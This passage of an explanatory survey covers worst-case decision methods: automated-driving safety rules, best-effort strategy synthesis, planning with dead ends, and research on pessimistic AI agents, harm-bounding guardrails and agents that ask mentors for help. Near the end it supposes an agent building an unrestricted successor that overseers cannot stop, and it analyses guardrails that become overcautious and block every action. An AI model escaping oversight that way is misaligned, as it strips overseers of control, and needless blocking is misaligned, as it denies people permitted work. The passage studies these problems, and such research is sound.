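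The standard leaves the numerical limits open, and the choice of limits can matter a lot. IEEE's review of research on pedestrians found average speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running into the road. A person two metres from a car's path would reach it in 1.3 seconds at the average speed and 0.16 seconds at the maximum. A car with a response time of half a second could not begin to brake before the faster person reached its path, so a designer who used the maximum would have to treat a collision with any pedestrian near the kerb as unavoidable.

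*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for four situations from recorded traffic. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves such refinements to regulators or manufacturers. Two manufacturers could choose different limits, and a car built to brake at 10 m/s² could drive ahead of one designed for cars in front to brake at no more than 5 m/s².

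The IEEE working group says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction. The group has since completed an amendment and a separate guide, which includes ways to choose and check numerical limits.

### The rules in 2026

Regulators have mostly adopted a different test, comparing the automated car with a good human driver. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). An automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). The January draft also required systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk (*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated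 driving systems*, Connected Automated Driving).

The global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185, a related measure covering vehicle approvals that countries recognize from one another, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026) dated July 30, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

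China is drafting mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such help within their operating conditions. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gave the UN working group a paper listing possible chapters on subjects such as safety cases and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

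Comparing an automated system with a human driver works like a baseline-relative criterion. If surrounding cars crush the car in the middle lane, a competent driver would have fared no better, so the crash does not count against the system. But the comparison can excuse crashes that the system could have avoided. Suppose a child runs out so close to a car that a person could not brake in time, though a computer could. A system that brakes as late as a person would match the human driver but violate the fifth rule of RSS.

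The result also depends on who the imagined driver is. A proposed amendment to the UN guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. It would let manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, without presuming that any one method is better than the others.

### Blameless cars can still crash

A car that is never at fault may still be in many crashes. Suppose an automated car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 10 m/s². A driver 15 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs 36.5 metres to stop and has 28.9, so the cars collide. If the automated car had braked at 5 m/s², the driver would have stopped with about six metres to spare. Under the rule for following distances, the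 driver behind is responsible because the gap was too short, even though the braking was needless.

A defender of RSS can answer that the fifth rule requires the car to avoid any crash it can, whoever would be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say that a car should be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This defense answers the criticism only when the car can tell that gentler braking would be enough, which it can't do if it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

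If the front car also had a formal duty to speed up whenever another car approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Under RSS, a car avoids such conflicts by working out a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeying the strictest one.

The more general reply is that a car can guarantee safety only if other road users behave as assumed. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a single car cannot ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. In the model, there would be no crashes if everyone complied with the assumptions, and Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) extends this point to systems that assist human drivers. On real roads, many drivers follow too closely, so the benefit depends on how often people break them.

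Crash records could measure this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that such records can establish safety in time. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again after every software change. They also distrust simulators, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may not show how people would react to another.

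The argument about mileage is strong for deaths but weaker for minor collisions, because they are far more common. If a fleet had one minor collision every 10,000 hours, a million hours of driving would produce about 100. That would be enough to reveal a large difference from human drivers, if the count included collisions that were others' fault.

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that cars conforming to it are safe with one another. They illustrate this with points on a plane, where two points are "safe" together if they are at most a distance δ apart. A regulator publishes one reference point, and each developer places a new point within δ of it. Two new points on opposite sides of the reference point can be 2δ apart, so both pass the test but are unsafe together.

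Their remedy is to approve only designs that are safe with every other design that could pass the reference test. With a single reference point, only that point qualifies. With more reference points, fewer designs pass the basic test, but more of those designs are certain to be safe together. A regulator could therefore allow more kinds of car by publishing a more demanding set of reference cars.

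## Strategies for goals that cannot be guaranteed

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can guarantee that a car will not cause a crash because the model assumes limits on what other drivers may do. For some tasks, no realistic limits would guarantee success. For example, no strategy guarantees that a robot can deliver a parcel in an office building if staff may lock a door along its route.

This problem arises in reactive synthesis, which the logician Alonzo Church proposed in the early 1960s. A designer describes a goal, and software computes a policy, called a strategy in this field, that achieves the goal under every allowed behaviour of the environment. The environment is everything the agent does not control.

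### When the software reports "unrealizable"

Designers usually state the goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about time, such as "the robot eventually delivers the parcel". A strategy for the agent specifies its next action after every possible sequence of moves by the environment, and a strategy for the environment specifies how it responds to the agent's actions. Together, the two strategies determine a single course of events. The agent's strategy is winning if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that satisfies the designer's assumptions.

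If no strategy is winning, standard software reports that the goal is "unrealizable" and returns no strategy. Every strategy fails against some environment, so all have the same worst case, as in version 1 of the meteor table, but some are still better than others. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. The system could handle many more if they did not all signal an emergency at the same time. But the standard method accounts only for the worst case and places no requirements on the system once the 101st plane breaks the assumption, so the system might then stop serving any plane at all.

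Adding assumptions can make a goal realizable. The software then looks for a strategy that satisfies the statement "if the assumptions hold, the agent achieves the goal", but a strategy can do that by making the assumptions false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

### Strategies that no other strategy dominates

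*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) proposes that the software return a strategy even when none can guarantee the goal. The paper applies dominance to strategies that either succeed or fail against each environment strategy. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

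This definition compares whole strategies, of which there may be infinitely many. An equivalent test looks at histories, where a history is everything the agent and the environment have done up to some moment. Each history has one of three values:

- winning, if some strategy guarantees success from that point on
- losing, if success is no longer possible against any environment that satisfies the assumptions
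- pending, in all other cases.

A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the value of every history it can lead to. It must guarantee success from a winning history and keep success possible from a pending one, but it may do anything from a losing one. If the agent can guarantee the goal from the start, the empty history is winning, so every best-effort strategy is a winning strategy.

A best-effort strategy always exists. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, outline a proof that starts with any strategy and repairs it. If the strategy achieves less than the value of some history, they replace everything it does from that history onwards with a strategy that achieves that value. Repeating this for the remaining histories produces a sequence of strategies whose limit has no such shortfalls.

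### The delivery robot and the locked door

Suppose a robot must take a parcel from the lobby to an office before the building closes at 6 pm. The staff may lock or unlock the one door on the way at any time. Once the robot is through the door, nobody can stop it. The table compares three strategies on three kinds of day.

| Strategy | Door open | Locked, then unlocked | Locked all day |
|---|---|---|---|
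| Stay in the lobby | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go to the door, but leave for good if it is locked | Delivers | Fails | Fails |
| Go to the door and wait if it is locked | Delivers | Delivers | Fails |

Standard synthesis reports "unrealizable" because the staff may keep the door locked all day. Best-effort synthesis rules out the strategies in the first two rows because waiting strictly dominates them. While the robot is in the lobby or at the locked door, the history is pending. Once it passes the door, the history is winning, and the robot must go on to the office. If the robot still has the parcel at 6 pm, the history is losing.

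Near-ties like those in the meteor table cannot arise here, because all failures count as equally bad. The drawback is that after 6 pm a best-effort strategy may have the robot throw the parcel in a bin instead of returning it to the lobby.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance to decide when an agent has an excuse for a bad result. The agent has no excuse if a strategy that dominates its own would have avoided the result in the same environment. A robot that left for good therefore has no excuse if the staff later unlocked the door. If they kept it locked all day, no strategy would have delivered the parcel, so the robot is not responsible for the failure and its regret is zero.

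### Why it is no harder to compute

The software turns the goal into a finite game in which each position records the state of the world and the progress toward the goal. It then finds the positions from which the agent can force success. It starts with the set of positions where the agent has already achieved the goal, and repeatedly adds any position where the agent has an action that leads back into the set whatever the response.

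Next, the software repeats the search but requires only that some response lead into the set. This adds positions from which the agent can succeed if the environment cooperates. In the example, the corridor beyond the door is in the first set, while the lobby and the locked door are only in the second. The final strategy takes the winning actions in the first set, the cooperative actions in the rest of the second set, and any legal action elsewhere. If the designer has made assumptions about the environment, a further calculation excludes responses that would make those assumptions impossible to satisfy.

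Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that standard synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, and Aminof and colleagues prove the same for best-effort synthesis. In the worst case, the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. This growth comes from building the board, which both methods must do. Searching the board a second time adds comparatively little time.

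### Measured costs

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, tested best-effort synthesis with goals in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for tasks that end. The agent had to set every bit of a binary counter to 1, but could raise the counter only when the environment requested an increase. The designer assumed that the environment would make between 1 and 10 such requests in a row. An eight-bit counter starting at zero needs 255 increases to reach all 1s, so the agent could succeed only if the environment made more requests than the assumption guaranteed.

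The fastest of three programs solved every eight-bit version, but none solved larger counters within the 1,000-second limit. Translating the logic into a board took most of the time, and the cooperative search took less than 10 percent. On some problems, the program was faster than standard synthesis. It translated the goal and the assumption separately, whereas the standard program translated them as one long formula and then spent time simplifying the result.

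In the planning study, published the same year, De Giacomo and colleagues used a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks while a person may move them. The person can always take the arch apart, so no strategy guarantees that the robot will finish it. In one run, the person helped by placing a block, and the robot then did nothing for a turn. The person removed one of the robot's blocks, the robot put it back, and the arch was eventually finished. Doing nothing did not violate the best-effort condition, because the robot could still complete the arch.

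In the timing tests, the robot had to place objects at given locations, again with no winning strategy available. A program that looked only for a winning strategy took 20 to 25 percent less time than best-effort synthesis, but had no strategy to return. Best-effort synthesis took 10 to 15 percent longer than a program that assumed cooperation. It handled up to 1,000 locations with one object but only up to 10 with six, because every extra object makes the goal formula longer. Best-effort synthesis can therefore still take a long time, even though it takes only a little longer than the alternatives.

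### Goals in tiers

A robot often has a modest goal it can guarantee and a better one it can't. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, order such goals so that each is harder than the one before and achieving it also achieves the earlier ones. At every moment, the strategy must guarantee the hardest goal it can and, subject to that, keep the hardest possible further goal within reach.

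Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building, where a manager may close the gates to two laboratories. The goals are:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II, in either order.
3. Clean Lab II first and Office D afterwards.

The robot can reach Office D without passing a gate, so it can guarantee the first goal. It cleans Office D and then goes to Lab II if the gates are still open. Under a best-effort strategy for the first goal alone, the robot might stop after Office D. Under one for the second goal alone, it might enter the laboratory first, and the manager might lock it in before it cleaned the office.

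The method needs one calculation for each tier and one for each pair of tiers, or 55 calculations for ten tiers. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the amount of computation grows only with the square of the number of tiers, but they do not report running times. The calculations can run in parallel.

The designer could use tiers to deal with the delivery robot's behaviour after 6 pm, making the parcel's safety the first goal and its delivery the second. But a guarantee always takes priority, however unlikely the danger. The cleaning robot gives up the third goal at the start because the manager might close the gates, even if that happens only once in ten years. The method avoids the tie that maximin produces within each tier but can be as cautious as maximin between tiers.

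### Too many strategies remain

Now suppose the office has a north door and a south door, and the robot has time to try only one. The staff lock the north door on one day in 100 and the south door on 99 days in 100. Going north and going south are both best-effort because each succeeds on some possible day when the other fails, so the software may return either.

Aminof and colleagues acknowledge that dominance cannot rank two such strategies without information about which environments matter more. They suggest using assumptions to provide that information. If the designer assumes that the staff never lock the north door, going north becomes a winning strategy. But the staff do lock it one day in 100, and a yes-or-no assumption can't distinguish rare events from common ones.

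A dominant strategy, one that dominates every other, would remove the ambiguity, but often none exists. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues explain that a strategy is dominant only if, at every pending history it can reach, every action other than the one it prescribes makes success impossible. Even with a single door, the robot can wait there or go back to the lobby and return later. Waiting does not dominate going back, because the staff could unlock the door only after the robot had left. Nobody expects this, but the definition counts every behaviour the designer has not excluded.

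*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, a 2021 conference paper, studies a criterion that requires a strategy to succeed whenever the environment's moves leave some way to succeed. Waiting at the single door meets this criterion. No strategy meets it when there are two doors and time for only one, just as no single policy suited the driver who could not tell which of two roads a flood had closed.

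### Undominated strategies when cost matters

Suppose the robot can also use an outside staircase that nobody can block. Taking the stairs uses 10 units of energy, and going through the door uses 1 if it is open. The robot again has time for only one attempt. If delivery is the only aim, taking the stairs is a winning strategy, so every best-effort strategy must also guarantee delivery. If energy also counts, the stairs no longer dominate the door, because the door uses less energy whenever it is open. Trying the door is then undominated, even though it may fail and the stairs guarantee delivery.

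Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian identify this problem in *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024), which studies games where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. Game theorists call undominated strategies admissible. In one of the paper's examples, one admissible strategy reaches the goal at a cost of 1 if the environment helps but otherwise might never reach it, while another reaches it at a cost of at most 10. Muvvala and colleagues call the first kind overly optimistic.

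One proposal is to use admissible winning strategies, which are undominated and guarantee the goal from any history where the agent can do so. Such a strategy always exists. Following one, the delivery robot would take the stairs. In a grid example, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding another agent. It needed an energy budget of at least 12 to take a route that guaranteed this. With a budget of 5, it had only strategies that relied on the other agent's cooperation.

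These strategies are harder to compute than best-effort ones because the right action may depend on how the agent reached its current position. The software therefore builds a tree of every sequence of events that stays within the energy budget. For a fixed budget, the computation time grows polynomially with the size of the game.

Muvvala and colleagues also describe a narrower rule that selects, from the strategies with the lowest worst-case cost, those with the lowest cost if the environment cooperates. In their version of the arch problem, the robot can put either a box or a cylinder on top, and moving the cylinder takes one more unit of energy. A person can keep undoing the work forever, so the worst-case cost is infinite for both. A best-effort strategy may use either block, while this rule selects the box.

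The rule is maximin with an optimistic tie-break, so how well a strategy does with a cooperative environment matters only when worst cases are exactly equal. Suppose one strategy always has a loss of 10, while another has a loss of 10.1 at worst and 1 if the environment cooperates. The rule selects the first, giving up a possible reduction of 9 to avoid a possible increase of 0.1.

### Planning when every route may end in failure

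If the designer knows how often the staff lock each door, the robot can maximize its chance of success and go north. Probabilities do not fully replace worst-case reasoning, however, because a strategy that is optimal against a random environment may still lose to a hostile one, as Bloem and colleagues note. If a door has an even chance of unlocking every minute and there is no deadline, a robot that waits will get through with probability 1, but a hostile guard could keep the door locked forever.

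Planning with known probabilities can also end in a tie. In a stochastic shortest-path problem, each step has a cost until the agent reaches a goal, and the planner minimizes the expected total. A dead end is a state from which the agent can never reach the goal, such as being stuck in a broken lift, so its costs accumulate forever. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, they all have infinite expected cost, and a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time ties with one that succeeds 1 percent of the time. Expected utility separated the actions in the meteor table because the payoff under the meteor was finite.

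Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, analyse two repairs. One gives failure a finite penalty, D. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a successful run costs c on average and a failed run costs only the penalty, the expected cost is

p × c + (1 − p) × D.

The table applies this formula to three routes for the delivery robot.

| Route | Chance of success (%) | Cost if successful | Expected cost, D = 10 | Expected cost, D = 1,000 | Expected cost, D = 100,000 |
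|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 95.0 | 100 | 95.5 | 145 | 5,095 |
| Medium | 94.9 | 10 | 10.0 | 60.5 | 5,109 |
| Short | 50.0 | 1 | 5.5 | 500.5 | 50,000.5 |

A penalty of 10 is so low that the robot takes the short route and fails half the time. The medium route is best for any D between about 20 and 85,500, so the designer needs only a rough idea of how bad failure is. Discounting later costs would also make the total finite, but it sets the penalty indirectly. With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, being stuck forever has a total cost of 100, regardless of how bad the designer considers a lost parcel.

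A planner can implement the penalty, D, by letting the agent stop in any state and adding D to its total cost. The agent may then abandon a task that it could complete. If D is 50 and the only route is certain to succeed at a cost of 100, the robot stops at once. But designers can usefully set different penalties for different failures, such as a higher one for blocking a fire exit than for losing a parcel.

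The other repair needs no penalty. The planner finds the policies with the highest chance of success, then selects the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) develops a similar rule. The planner now prefers the 99 percent route to the 1 percent route, and it never accepts a lower chance of success to reduce cost. In the table, though, it selects the long route, accepting ten times the cost for one extra delivery in 1,000, as it would with a sufficiently large penalty. A tiny difference in the chance of failure determines the choice, much as the 0.1 did in the meteor table.

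Counting only the cost of successful runs can also favor a wasteful policy. Suppose two policies each succeed 90 percent of the time. The first has a cost of 9 when it succeeds and 500 before it reaches a dead end, and the second has costs of 10 and 5. The rule selects the first, although its average cost is 58.1 and the second's is 9.5. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, still maximize the chance of success first but also count the cost of failed runs before they reach a dead end, so their rule selects the second policy.

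## A pessimistic agent that asks for help when its worst case is zero

A planner can penalize dead ends only if its model contains them. In an unfamiliar world, an agent may meet kinds of failure its designers never thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that should avoid even these failures. It plans for the worst case among the explanations it finds plausible. If that worst case is zero whatever it does, it lets a mentor, such as a human operator or a trusted program, choose the action.

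### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it gains experience. The list can be infinite and can include every world a computer could simulate, so it is a mild assumption that the true world is on it. But nobody can run the agent except with very simple lists.

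To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy that solves

max over policies π of min over kept models ν of V(π, ν),

where V is the expected discounted return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The kept models are an uncertainty set that the agent builds from its own experience, much as offline learners build one from a log.

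This rule discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent also needs a way to discover good strategies. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the return X that this mentor would get in this world. The agent defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the agent's own best worst-case return and Z is a random positive number. It also defers if Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

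### A model in which nothing helps

Suppose an agent has three world-models and can work or wait. Model C predicts a reward of zero from now on, whatever the agent does. The table gives the returns under each model and the worst cases for two values of β.

| Action | Model A (probability 0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Worst case, β = 0.85 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
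| Work | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, models A and B are enough because their total of 0.9 exceeds β, so the agent leaves out model C and works. With β = 0.95, it needs all three models, and both actions have a worst case of zero. This is the same tie as in the meteor table, and under the zero condition the agent lets the mentor decide.

If the mentor then earns any reward above zero, this refutes model C, and its probability falls to zero. If A and B predicted the reward equally well, their probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The worst cases are again 0.7 and 0.4, so the agent can decide for itself.

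This recovery assumes that every true reward is at least some fixed amount above zero. A designer could ensure this by scoring the agent from 1 to 10. The agent still considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one. There may be infinitely many models like C, each predicting that rewards will stop at a different future step, and the agent can refute each only when that step arrives. But their prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total for the models not yet refuted shrinks towards zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition occurs only finitely often, but they give no limit on the number of times.

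The condition is met only when the worst case is exactly zero. Suppose model C instead predicts a return of 0.001 for working and 0.002 for waiting. The agent's own policy is then to wait, because the predicted return for waiting is 0.001 higher. The random comparison with the mentor gives some protection. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the mentor would get 0.8 under models A and B, the agent defers about 36 percent of the time and waits otherwise.

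### The two guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

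The other guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program could recognize from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E falls to zero. This holds even if the designers don't know how to describe E.

The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore takes another action with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

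The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. If c and w are both one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. But a set that covers so much of the agent's belief is also more likely to contain a model like C. The more pessimism the designer demands for safety, the more decisions the mentor may have to make. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which could greatly raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

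### If the mentor is absent or helpless

Without a mentor, the zero condition leaves every policy tied, so the agent chooses arbitrarily. This does no harm if model C is true. If C is false, any action will refute it by earning a positive reward, but some actions may be dangerous. Suppose a third action, Gamble, returns 1 under model A but causes an explosion and returns 0 under model B. With C in the set, all three actions have a worst case of zero, so the agent can no longer tell from the worst cases that Gamble is more dangerous than Work.

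The agent could lower β until the worst cases differ. In the example, it would drop model C and choose to work. But the safety guarantee depends on keeping improbable models that predict disaster after an unprecedented event, and lowering β may remove those as well.

A mentor who knows no more than the agent is little better than an arbitrary choice. The performance guarantee still holds, but it ensures only that the agent matches a poor mentor. The safety guarantee allows the mentor to cause E, so it prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can avoid it in the situations where the agent asks for help.

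### Bounding the chance of harm

Pessimism can also be part of a separate guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that might be too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares its guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Nobody knows which member is right, but the true chance of harm cannot exceed the highest chance any member predicts.

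To leave out implausible theories, the guardrail ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. For theories with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these shares are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. An α of 0.2 keeps the two most probable theories, while an α of 0.05 keeps all three. The bound is then

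P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max over kept theories τ of P(harm | action, τ).

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step, provided α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This is because evidence from the true world seldom counts heavily against the true theory. The chance that the theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

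They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward. Actual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The guardrail blocks an arm if its bound on the chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C. The episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

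Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost all actions, so there were few explosions but little reward, even when C was higher. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averages the chance of harm over all theories.

The experiment's settings explain the blocking. The 1,024 possible hidden lists are equally probable at the start, so if α is below about 0.001, the guardrail keeps them all for the first pull, including the one on which every feature counts. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. For an arm with four features, the chance of an explosion averages about 7 percent across all the lists, with a maximum of 45 percent. With C at 10 percent, the cautious guardrail would therefore block this arm, although a guardrail that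 averages would allow it.

Only arms with two features or fewer, about one in 18, pass the cautious test. In roughly 57 percent of episodes, none of the ten arms would pass, and the episode would end before the first pull. A 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, well within this range. A higher C would allow more pulls, but even a 10 percent risk on every pull gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion over 25 pulls.

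Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

### When refusal is as dangerous as action

In the slot-machine experiment, blocking every arm loses some reward but harms nobody. Suppose instead that a guardrail checks the decisions of a program controlling a dam during a flood. Under one theory the dam is sound, and under the other it will fail whatever the program does. The table gives the chance of failure in percent.

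| Action | Sound dam (probability 0.9) | Doomed dam (0.1) | Highest chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 100 | 19.0 |
| Close the gates | 20 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |

If the guardrail keeps both theories, any limit below 100 percent blocks all three options, including doing nothing, so the program has no permitted option. A limit of 100 percent allows all three. Averaging over the theories ranks the options correctly, but a limit of 10 percent would still block them all.

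The guardrail could instead limit how much risk an action adds compared with doing nothing. Opening the gates lowers the risk by 9 percentage points if the dam is sound and leaves it unchanged if the dam is doomed, so the guardrail would allow it. A limit of 5 points would block closing the gates, which could add 10. But this criterion is baseline-relative, so opening the gates only ties with doing nothing, as Work tied with Wait in the meteor table when Wait was the baseline.

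### How often an agent has to ask

Asking for help is practical only if the agent can ask less often as it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an agent can't reduce its rate of asking to zero and still avoid catastrophe. In their model, the agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the payoffs. For any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are problems where catastrophe becomes almost certain over time, even though the mentor would never cause one.

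For example, suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has up to a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per round. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

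The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning program could learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent can then predict the mentor's action and take it if it has seen the mentor do the same in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks for help. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of rounds grows, the rate of asking falls to zero, and so does the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's. This guarantee has little value if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

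*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which some moves are irreversible and the agent must also earn rewards. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and without help the agent can only guess which is which.

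With help, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, but it may have to ask very often. The bound on requests over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

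### Making the agent afraid of losing what it has

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to the idealized agent but has it maximize expected return instead of planning for the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it could lose far more from a novel plan than it could gain. If its best expected return falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

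Suppose model C in the earlier example now predicts a reward of −L at every step, whatever the agent does. The expected returns are 0.75 − 0.1L for working and 0.39 − 0.1L for waiting. Model C lowers both by the same amount, so working is always better. With L = 9, the agent works. With L = 99, both returns are below −1, so the mentor decides even though the actions are not tied.

A large L is necessary for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never cause an unprecedented event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + c), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and c is a constant. Each extra bit therefore doubles the L required. They also bound the expected number of steps at which the low-return rule applies:

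L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor and w is again the prior probability of the true model. This improves on the earlier finding that the zero condition occurs finitely often, though the bound can be large. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and w equal to one in a million, it is about 138,000 steps. The result assumes that true rewards are never negative, much as Cohen and Hutter assume that they are never zero.

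The agent also eventually performs at least about as well as the best of several mentors. But under the schedule used in the proof, with γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control through random handovers about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, and 26 percent around the billionth.

Like its predecessor, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it avoids beneficial as well as dangerous novelty, so it may never achieve anything its mentors cannot. A mentor who takes over also inherits the situation the agent has created. If the agent has already built a successor without the same restrictions, the mentor may be unable to stop it.

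### Learning when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. It can instead follow a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore try the policy in situations that are not too unfamiliar and stop using it wherever the results show that it does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round falls to zero.

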